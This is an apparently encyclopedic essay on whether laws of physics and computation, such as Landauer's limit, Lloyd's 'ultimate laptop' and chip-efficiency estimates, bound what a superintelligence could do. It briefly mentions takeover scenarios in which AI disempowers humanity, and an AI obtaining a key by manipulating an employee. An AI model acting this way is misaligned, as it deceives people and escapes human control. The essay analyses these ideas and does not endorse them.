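# Physical and computational limits as bounds on advanced AI

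## How arguments from physical limits work

Arguments from physical limits are attempts to work out what artificial intelligence (AI) could or could not do from the laws of physics and the theorems of mathematics. Computing releases heat, signals travel no faster than light, and some problems would take any computer longer than the age of the universe to solve. These facts hold however intelligent a system is. Writers cite them both to argue that machines can never far surpass humans and to argue that machines could.

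The debate is mostly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Physical limits matter to this debate because even a superintelligence must obey physical law. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the threshold at a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting superintelligence in 1965. He argued that a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, so it can build a better machine, which can build a better one still. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff takes months or a few years. Some people imagine a much quicker one. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which argues against the idea,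 describes a takeoff that lasts only days or hours, after which the AI disempowers humanity. An account of how AI systems could gain control over humanity against its will is called a takeover scenario.

### Why start from physics

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so much of the writing about it relies on comparison. One argument is that humans came to dominate other animals by being smarter, so a smarter machine might do the same to humans. Another is that AI may belong with domed cities and jet packs, which never arrived. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker to that effect. But whoever makes the argument also picks the comparison. AI could be compared to a chimpanzee raised in a family home, which may one day maul its owners, or to a golden retriever, which almost certainly won't, and neither comparison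 shows which animal AI resembles.

*Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. It warns that people who rely on a single precedent risk blind spots and overconfidence, but still defends analogies as useful.

Walsh argues that faster chips will not by themselves make a machine more intelligent. He adapts a comparison from the writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He writes that with thousands of years of training, a dog might well learn to play a decent game, since its brain is a neural network very similar to ours. He adds that the dog argument will remain speculation until somebody can run the experiment on an accurate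 digital dog. That seems right, and his own claim about training a dog is speculation for the same reason.

The laws of thermodynamics apply to brains, graphics chips and machines nobody has thought of yet, so an argument based on them doesn't need a comparison. They also yield numbers that a doubtful reader can check by redoing the calculation. Another reason for focusing on physics is convenience. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, leaves out human obstacles to AI progress and covers only physical ones because these are "easier to analyse". But as the note acknowledges, regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physics does, so the limits that are easiest to calculate may not be the ones that matter.

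### The four steps

Arguments of this kind share a form, though few writers set it out in full:

1. A law of physics or mathematics holds for every possible machine, or for every machine of a certain type.
2. The law puts an upper bound (a value that a quantity cannot exceed) on something measurable.
3. A linking premise, which is an empirical claim, connects that quantity to what an AI can do.
4. A conclusion about AI follows.

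In 1961, for example, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine that erases one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat that depends only on the temperature. This law limits how many bits a machine can erase with one joule of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. At room temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

AI researchers measure computation in FLOP rather than in bits erased. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Forethought estimates that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because two numbers go in and only one comes out, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. A chip could then do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 did about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors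 of ten). Such a gap between an upper bound and what machines or humans manage now is usually called headroom.

An argument from this bound to a conclusion about AI needs further premises, for instance that engineers can build chips close to the bound and that an AI with millions of times more arithmetic per joule would be much more capable. Either premise could be false, and a later section examines such premises one by one. The law also covers only machines that erase information. A reversible computer, which could run each of its steps backwards, would in principle escape it, and Forethought notes that the true ceiling could therefore be higher.

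### Ceilings and headroom

People can use the same limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule to argue for opposite conclusions. A sceptic argues that no ordinary chip will ever exceed it, so anything that requires more operations per joule is out of reach. Someone who expects very capable AI argues that chips have a lot of room to improve, because the limit is millions of times higher than what they now deliver.

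Chalmers makes the second kind of argument, but compares the physical limits with human brains rather than chips. He considers a "speed explosion", in which AI designers double their own speed, then double it again in half the time, and so on without end. He grants that physics rules out endless doubling. But he argues that human processing is unlikely to be even close to the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time. He presents this as a prima facie judgment and does no calculation.

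Ceiling and headroom arguments need different premises to link the physical limit to their conclusions. A ceiling argument works only if every way of reaching the AI's goal requires more than the limit allows. For example, an AI that cannot forecast next month's rain can still stay dry by carrying an umbrella. For a headroom argument to work, nothing else can stop progress before the physical limit does.

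Whether a bound is tight or loose matters for headroom. A bound is tight if real systems can come near it, and loose if other obstacles stop them far below it. The speed of light is a tight bound for a radio message and a very loose one for a car. The physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", discussed in the next section, is the fastest computer that a kilogram of matter could make. It sets a loose bound for anything a factory can build.

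Loose bounds are not much use to a sceptic either. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a limit that AI reaches only after using up the universe's resources comes "a bit too late for us". The essay places the real limit within about an order of magnitude of our own level of knowledge, because Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) is slowing down. A limit there would matter, but it is a forecast about the chip industry, with some support from the physics of very small transistors, rather than a law of physics.

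### Walsh against Yampolskiy

Walsh is sure that machines will outdo people, and in 2016 he expected it to happen within 30 or 40 years. But he gives six arguments against the "technological singularity", which he defines as the point where a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon passing ours by orders of magnitude. Two of these arguments treat limits as upper bounds.

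Walsh's argument begins with physical limits that apply to any thinking machine. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, nobody can know a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time, and nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. He concedes that the limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than those on a brain, so he looks for a closer limit in the regularities that emerge in complex systems. His example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He thinks intelligence may have a similar limit. He sees no reason to think that humans are near it, and little reason to think that it must be far above them.

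In the four-step form, this argument has a solid first step, but the later steps are mostly missing. The uncertainty principle limits the precision of a measurement, and Walsh never connects that precision to anything a machine would need to improve itself. Dunbar's number is more relevant, but it describes a pattern in primates, so applying it to machines is another analogy.

The other argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Exponentially improving computers cannot keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially. Faster computers also don't help with undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Walsh admits that many of these results concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of rules of thumb that do well in practice on problems that are extremely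 hard in the worst case. But he argues that these rules of thumb also have limits, so even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers will fail on some classes of problem.

Yampolskiy opposed Walsh's arguments, although he had published much the same ones a year before Walsh did. He had listed the physical limits in more detail and added that some tasks have a maximum level of performance. Checkers, for example, has been completely solved, so nobody will ever play it better than a program that already exists. In 2017 he revisited these arguments with more sympathy for the other side. His point about physical limits is an example of the headroom use. They exist, he writes, but "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice", in which case an intelligence explosion would look the same to us with or without them. On undecidable problems he rejects the linking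 premise, because a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

This last reply is persuasive. People cannot solve undecidable problems either, and a machine that failed at all of them could still outdo every human at chemistry or chip design. Walsh would need an intractable problem that a system must solve to become more intelligent. He comes close elsewhere in the paper, where he suggests that the problems involved in becoming more intelligent may get harder faster than the system improves. That could be true, but it is a conjecture about AI research that no theorem supports.

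Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He suggests that the constants of nature may change over time, perhaps faster than AI improves, but he doesn't say which constants or by how much. He also expects quantum computers, or some undiscovered form of "hypercomputation", to overcome the limits from computational complexity. But quantum computers cannot decide undecidable problems, and nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer.

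The two men hardly differ on the laws, but they disagree about how far away the limits are and whether a superintelligence would need to cross them. Neither gives a figure for the distance.

### A later exchange, with figures

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that AI is very near its physical limits. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything humans can, including physical work. A chip must move data to the place where it does the arithmetic, and he says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic more than that of moving data, so a designer can easily put more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory can supply with data. Chip makers have worked around this with one-off improvements, such as storing numbers in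 fewer bits, but he thinks they have now run out of them. He expects the scaling-up of AI to continue for only one or perhaps two more years. He thinks human brains face a similar limit, because a pregnant woman has to supply energy to two of them and her gut could not provide enough if they were bigger.

Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI published a reply the same month. According to the company's summary of it, *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. The summary calls the unused capacity "headroom". Together AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but other engineers could check figures like these.

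Using the chips fully would speed up training by a factor of five, which is less than one order of magnitude, whereas Forethought found 6.5 orders of magnitude. Both figures can be right, because Fu measures the room for improvement up to what existing chips could do and Forethought measures it up to Landauer's limit. Dettmers disputes how much chips can improve between those two points. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that chips can still become about 200 times more energy-efficient without a change in the basic technology. Dettmers, who judges chips by performance per unit of cost, expects no meaningful improvement. Landauer's limit is far above both forecasts, so it doesn't help decide between them.

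### Why a ceiling leaves the pace open

Even if everyone agreed on how far today's chips are from Landauer's limit, it would still be unclear how long they would take to reach it. Walsh cites Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule have doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s. At that rate, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or between 21 and 22 doublings, would close in about 34 years. If instead AI took over chip design and each doubling took half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion, the same gap would close in a little over three years. Landauer's limit is consistent with both schedules, and with chip progress stopping next year.

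Diminishing returns do not settle the matter either. Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever without getting beyond double its starting level, if it gains half that level, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose total grows without limit. He is right about the mathematics, but the total passes 10 only at the 12,367th term. If each term stood for a generation of machines, this growth would not support predictions of a fast takeoff.

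## The highest speed and memory that physics allows

Walsh and Yampolskiy gave no figure for the distance to the physical limits, but Lloyd had already calculated such limits in 2000. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* works out the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, whatever it is made of. This "ultimate laptop" performs about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. The calculation needs little beyond a few constants of nature, chiefly the speed of light and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects.

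### Why energy limits speed

A machine has to change to compute. When a bit flips from 0 to 1, the physical system that stores it must move into a state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one with certainty. In 1998, Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system's energy limits how quickly this can happen. If E is the system's average energy, measured from its lowest possible energy, the change takes at least πħ/(2E). Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

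The proof starts from the fact that a quantum system that changes has no single definite energy. Its state is a blend of components with different energies, and each component behaves like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. All the hands start out pointing the same way. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands, weighted by their share in the blend, cancel out.

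After a time t, the hand of a component with energy Eₙ has turned through the angle Eₙt/ħ. The hands cancel when the weighted sums of the cosines and of the sines of these angles are both zero. For any angle x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Taking the weighted sum of this inequality over all the components gives 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ), which rearranges to t ≥ πħ/2E.

Older results limited how fast a system can change using the spread of its energies instead of the average. A system with a low average energy can have an enormous spread, so these results did not rule out arbitrarily fast change at low average energy.

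If one operation takes at least πħ/2E, a system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. Lloyd assumes the computer can use all the energy in a kilogram of matter, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². This puts the limit at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Margolus and Levitin add that this rate holds only for a system that alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long series of new states can reach only half that rate, but the difference is too small to affect any argument about AI.

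Adding logic gates (the devices that perform single operations) does not raise the total number of operations per second that a computer can perform with a fixed energy E. If a designer divides the energy equally among N gates, each gate has E/N and runs N times more slowly than a single gate with all the energy would, so the total stays the same. The designer can choose between a few fast gates and many slow ones, and the best choice depends on how much of the job can be done in parallel.

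### Why entropy limits memory

A system that can be in W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Physicists have counted such states since the nineteenth century, because a system's entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The highest entropy that a computer's energy and volume permit therefore determines the most bits it can store.

Nobody can calculate the maximum memory of a kilogram of matter in a litre exactly, because that would take a complete theory of particles and gravity. Lloyd estimates it by treating the litre as if it held only radiation with a total energy of mc². This gives a temperature of about 600 million degrees and a memory of 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. The estimate is not very sensitive to his assumption, since ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would increase the memory only tenfold.

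Jacob Bekenstein had published a more general limit in 1981. Under the Bekenstein bound, anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this comes to about 10⁴² bits, eleven orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate. Black holes reach the bound exactly, but a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of only about 10⁻²⁷ metres, which lowers the bound to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

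The best-known limit on speed dates from 1962, when Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed that no computer can process more than mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics of the derivation said Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. This relation limits how fast a system with a given spread of energies can change. People often take it to mean that measuring an energy precisely takes a long time, which Lloyd calls a fallacy. Other critics said that Bremermann had overlooked systems in which several states share the same energy, and nonlinear effects in communication. Margolus and Levitin also point out that earlier bounds based on average energy concerned the sending of bits rather than changes of state. Despite the objections to its derivation, Bremermann's figure is close to Lloyd's,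 at exactly a quarter of it.

### What the ultimate laptop would have to be

An ordinary laptop has as much energy per kilogram as the ultimate one, but nearly all of it is locked up in the mass of its particles. To reach the limit, the machine would have to turn all its matter into energy and use that energy for logic. Lloyd writes that its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang".

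The operator would also need complete control over this fireball, down to its exact quantum state. Some operations would still go wrong, and correcting errors means erasing bits, which gives off heat. Lloyd estimates that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, a machine the size of a milk carton would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He concludes that it would have to run more slowly than the limit.

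He also describes a less extreme version, which leaves the matter as it is and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and the electrical forces within atoms would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, so this machine could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Nobody knows how to build it either, and getting data in and out would be slow. At 10¹² bits per second, reading a hundredth of its memory would take thousands of years.

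### The distance from a real chip

A chip that draws a kilowatt, roughly what the largest AI chips draw, performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second at Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If the chip and its cooling weigh about a kilogram, Lloyd's limit is higher by a factor of 5 × 10³⁴, or almost 35 orders of magnitude. But Lloyd counts elementary logic operations, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred of those, so the gap is about 32 orders of magnitude when both are measured in the same operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second, which is 30 orders of magnitude below one ultimate laptop.

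Most of the gap comes from how little energy a chip uses. By a rough calculation, a one-kilowatt chip running at one or two billion cycles a second uses less than a millionth of a joule per cycle, about 23 orders of magnitude less than the energy of its mass. The other nine orders of magnitude in the gap come from how the chip uses that energy. Reilly and Lloyd explain that each logic gate moves millions of electrons to do a job that one particle could do in principle.

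Whether the bound is loose depends on which energy is used for E. Lloyd notes that experimental quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the theorem permits if E is only the energy of the interaction that flips them, so the bound is tight for a single quantum bit. When E is the energy of the whole machine's mass, the bound is far out of reach.

### Markov's review and the diffraction limit

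Chip designers have had little use for bounds of this kind. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, the computer scientist Igor Markov (2014) reviewed dozens of limits to see how closely real machines could approach them. He describes some as "hopelessly loose" and says engineers can ignore them. According to Markov, Lloyd's bound would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 years (Lloyd himself wrote 250), while the industry's roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20. Markov found a few tighter limits, including one on the time signals take to cross a machine, which a later section covers.

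Other limits looked tight until engineers found a way round them. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and diffraction blurs the image. With light of wavelength λ and the best lenses available, the smallest spot is about λ/2.8 across. The industry's lasers had a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which gives a spot of 69 nanometres, so they should have been no good for transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers used them for the 45-nanometre generation of chips anyway, then for the 22-nanometre one, and by 2014 for the 14-nanometre one. (These names had stopped matching the size of any particular feature, but the real features were still well below 69 nanometres.)

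They did it partly by lighting the mask at an angle and partly with software that works out how the image will blur and shifts the edges of the mask to compensate. The mask may then no longer look much like the circuit it prints. "Clearly, some limits are formulated to be broken!" Markov writes. But the light still diffracted as the formula predicts. The mistake was in the linking premise, described in the first section, which here was the assumption that nobody could print a feature smaller than the smallest spot.

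### Later work on the bounds

Lloyd's figure depends on a similar premise, that each operation takes the machine to a new distinguishable state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum computer for which this is false. It has an internal counter that tracks the current step and starts spread over many steps at once. The program begins with idle steps, so none of the work is done in advance. As the counter advances, the machine's state at each step overlaps almost completely with its state at the step before. A whole run passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many operations it contains. The number of operations per second per joule can therefore grow without limit as programs get longer.

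Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gets a similar effect with one quantum bit, which rotates by a small angle for each 1 in a string of digits. Its two possible positions need to be distinguishable only at the final measurement, so each rotation takes far less energy than a full flip.

Energy alone does not impose the limit on computing speed that people usually quote, but Jordan expects a limit once one also assumes a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed. He leaves open whether his design could withstand noise.

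Other results are stricter than Lloyd's. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, shows that if the part of a computer that applies the gates behaves classically, the rate of successive gates can grow only with the square root of the power. Doubling the rate then takes four times the power. This applies to every conventional computer, though Woods derives only the scaling, not a maximum speed for a given machine. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system can never quite reach the Margolus-Levitin limit if it has some probability of being in each of its possible states, as it would under thermal noise.

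Ng, in *Clocks, Computers, Black Holes, Spacetime Foam, and Holographic Principle*, combines quantum mechanics with gravity and limits a one-kilogram black hole to 10³⁵ operations per second, far below Lloyd's limit of 10⁵¹. The two limits may largely measure different things, because Ng's applies to "simple" computers, which do not divide into parts that work separately. Dividing Lloyd's total by the black hole's 4 × 10¹⁶ bits gives about 10³⁴ operations per bit per second, which is much closer to Ng's limit.

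Somebody could try to use relativity to get around these limits, by leaving a computer running, spending a while where time passes more slowly, and coming back after the machine has had centuries to work. Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that the speed-up from such schemes can grow at most exponentially, at a rate set by the energies that the traveller and the computer can withstand. This limit is very generous. At one electronvolt, about the energy of a chemical bond, it would allow the speed-up to multiply by e (about 2.7) some 10¹⁵ times every second.

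### What a limit this distant excludes

A limit 32 orders of magnitude away still rules out plans whose required computation grows fast enough, such as guessing a long cryptographic key. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and testing one key per operation, would try every 256-bit key in just over two minutes. Trying every 512-bit key, of which there are about 10¹⁵⁴, would take it some 10⁷² years. According to *Natural Intelligence* (2025), the entire universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. A quantum search needs only about the square root as many steps, so a cautious designer would double the key length again, and then no superintelligence could find the key by trying them all. It might still discover a flaw in the cipher or talk an employee into handing over the key, neither of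 which requires many operations.

The limit also cannot show that human-level AI is impossible, because a human brain already performs at that level with less than 1.5 kilograms of matter. It does not constrain a fast takeoff either. If an AI made its hardware ten billion times faster within a year, the hardware would still be 22 orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop.

The gap also gives little support to people who expect such a takeoff. Closing most of it would require turning matter into energy and computing with the fireball, and Lloyd warns that there may be no way to reach his limits, however ingenious the designers. An ordinary chip would reach Landauer's limit on heat long before that.

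## Heat: the energy cost of computing

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat an ordinary computer releases, and real machines are far closer to this limit than to Lloyd's. Physicists have erased single bits while releasing less than twice this minimum. Whole processors release millions of times the minimum, and people disagree about how far the human brain is above it.

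### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two physical states. Erasing the bit means resetting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the cell and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. At temperature T, they do this by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C).

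Computing has to give off heat only when it loses information. Flipping a bit loses none, because a second flip restores it. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin it is 75 times smaller than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to room temperature, and even a perfect one would use enough energy to cancel the saving exactly.

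For half a century nobody could measure so little heat, until Antoine Bérut and colleagues did it in 2012 with a microscopic glass bead in water. A laser held the bead in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. They lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the trap so that the bead ended up in the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's movements, and it approached kT ln 2 as they ran the cycle more slowly. A more precise experiment in 2014 gave the same result. In 2016 another group flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the minimum.

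Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit in a limited time takes work beyond Landauer's limit, and that this extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed. A machine could therefore reach the limit only by working infinitely slowly. Some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, have argued that the usual derivations of the limit are circular, but the measurements fit the formula and the people arguing about AI accept it.

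### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a reversible computer, which avoids the limit by never losing information, can run any program. The computer keeps a record of every step. When it has the answer, it copies it to blank memory and then runs the program backwards, which clears the record without erasing any information.

This roughly doubles the running time, but the record takes up an enormous amount of memory. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, each of which would otherwise lose ten bits, would fill more than a thousand terabytes every second. In 1989 Bennett found a method that uses less memory, in which the computer works in segments and clears the record as it goes, keeping a few saved states to restart from. In the simplest version, doubling the length of a program requires room for only one more saved state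 but triples the number of steps. A program with a million segments would need about twenty saved states and take over 3,000 times as many steps as on an ordinary machine. Keeping more saved states reduces the number of extra steps.

The hardware also has to run slowly. An ordinary chip discharges a wire all at once and loses the stored energy as heat. A circuit that moves the charge gradually can recover most of the energy, and taking ten times as long cuts the loss about tenfold. The designer then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time.

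Physicists disagree about whether any of this will prove practical. Markov described superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that released less heat than Landauer's limit, but added that they apparently failed to scale up. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed several physicists for a study of the brain. *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) records the case for reversible computing from one of its few specialists, whose approach combines reversible programs with hardware that wastes almost no energy. *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports instead that physicists in the relevant field ignore the idea as "a non-starter".

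Frank later joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that in 2025 announced a test chip that recovers part of the energy in its circuits. The company has said it is aiming for an AI processor in 2027. Beating Landauer's limit would mean recovering all but about a millionth of the energy, and the test chip is still very far from that.

### From bits to arithmetic

Forethought converted 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule by assuming that an 8-bit operation erases ten bits, but the actual number of bits depends on the circuit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a pseudonymous post (DaemonicSigil, 2023), puts the maximum at 16, which is every bit of both inputs. If an operation erases 8 to 16 bits, the limit is 2 to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

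These counts treat a multiplication as a single step. If each of the few hundred logic gates in a real multiplier erased one bit, as in an ordinary design, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, less than a tenth of the higher figure. The higher figure is therefore the limit for circuits that are reversible internally and erase bits only at the end.

Numerical precision matters just as much for real chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's specifications, its B200, announced two years later, performs about 2.3 × 10¹² at 16 bits, 4.5 × 10¹² at 8 bits and 9 × 10¹² at 4 bits. Forethought's round figure of 10¹³ for chips in 2025 therefore fits 4-bit arithmetic better than 8-bit. At 8 bits, the B200 falls short of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule by a factor of about seven million.

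### How much better transistors can get

Nearly all chips use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch wires between two voltages. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS can become. Forethought's figure of a possible 200-fold improvement comes from this paper.

They start with the transistor, which needs an energy barrier high enough that random thermal motion does not switch it by accident. Ordinary logic loses that energy as heat every time it switches. They estimate that the practical minimum is between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and that a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, depending on how much circuitry the chip needs besides the multiplier.

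Wires also use energy, because a chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it. This takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Making wires thinner barely reduces this energy, since capacitance depends mainly on length, and a centimetre of chip wiring had about the same capacitance in 2022 as in 2007. The H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that much wire at 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 8,000 times Landauer's minimum.

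Halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it would pass at most about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. They assume a future chip will need between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way giving a range of 40 to 1,000 times.

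The newer B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, which leaves room for a further gain of about 130 times. At 4 bits the remaining factor is larger, about 520, because real chips gain less from low precision than the square rule predicts. The improvement from the H100 to the B200 is close to the trend that Ho and colleagues report, a doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes about 21 years. Koomey's faster doubling, which Walsh cited, held only until about 2000.

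The estimate leaves out any technology fundamentally different from today's, such as optical wiring, analog circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. Some limits on transistors also depend on the material. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* cites an estimate that heat would make transistor gates shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres switch at random, but notes that materials other than silicon could allow shorter gates.

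Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became much cheaper but no more energy-efficient, the electricity bill would limit how much computation a budget could buy.

### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts. To compare its efficiency with a chip's, we need to know how much computation would do the same job, which nobody can measure directly. The best-known attempt to estimate it is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross them each second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's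 effect. Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software.

Landauer's principle gives a separate upper bound on how much the brain computes. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second if each FLOP erases ten bits. This bound is very loose. The physicist Jared Kaplan, whom Open Philanthropy also interviewed, compared the method to limiting the number of fraudulent votes in an American election by the population of the world. He still found it useful as an answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

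Dividing Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the brain's 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about eleven times better than a B200 at 8 bits. Across his full range, the brain could be anywhere from nine times less efficient than the B200 to a thousand times more efficient. It would still fall short of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule by a factor of 6,000 to 60 million. These ratios are a little artificial, because Carlsmith estimated how much computation a computer would need to match the brain, not how many operations the brain performs.

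Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. His reason was that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He pointed out that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

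### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a machine of its size. His answer differs so much from Yudkowsky's mainly because he thinks a useful bit takes more energy than kT ln 2. A bit held with only that much energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, comes out wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts, it fails about once in a hundred tries. Cannell allows 1 electronvolt for reliable switching, about 50 times Landauer's minimum. This is within the range Ho and colleagues give for ordinary transistors.

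He then applies the same energy figure to wires. He models a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes up to 1 electronvolt. Over a millimetre, the total is about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit, or 10 femtojoules at a lower voltage with elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips use between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit over the same distance. The model predicts that all the wiring in a brain uses between 0.1 and 1 watt.

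Cannell treats each synapse as an analog device that multiplies to a precision of roughly 8 bits. He calculates that such a device needs about 100,000 charged particles to get a reliable result, because individual particles move erratically. He puts the minimum power for all the brain's synapses at between 0.1 and 1 watt as well. On these estimates, the brain's actual consumption, which he takes to be about 10 watts, is not far above the minimum it needs.

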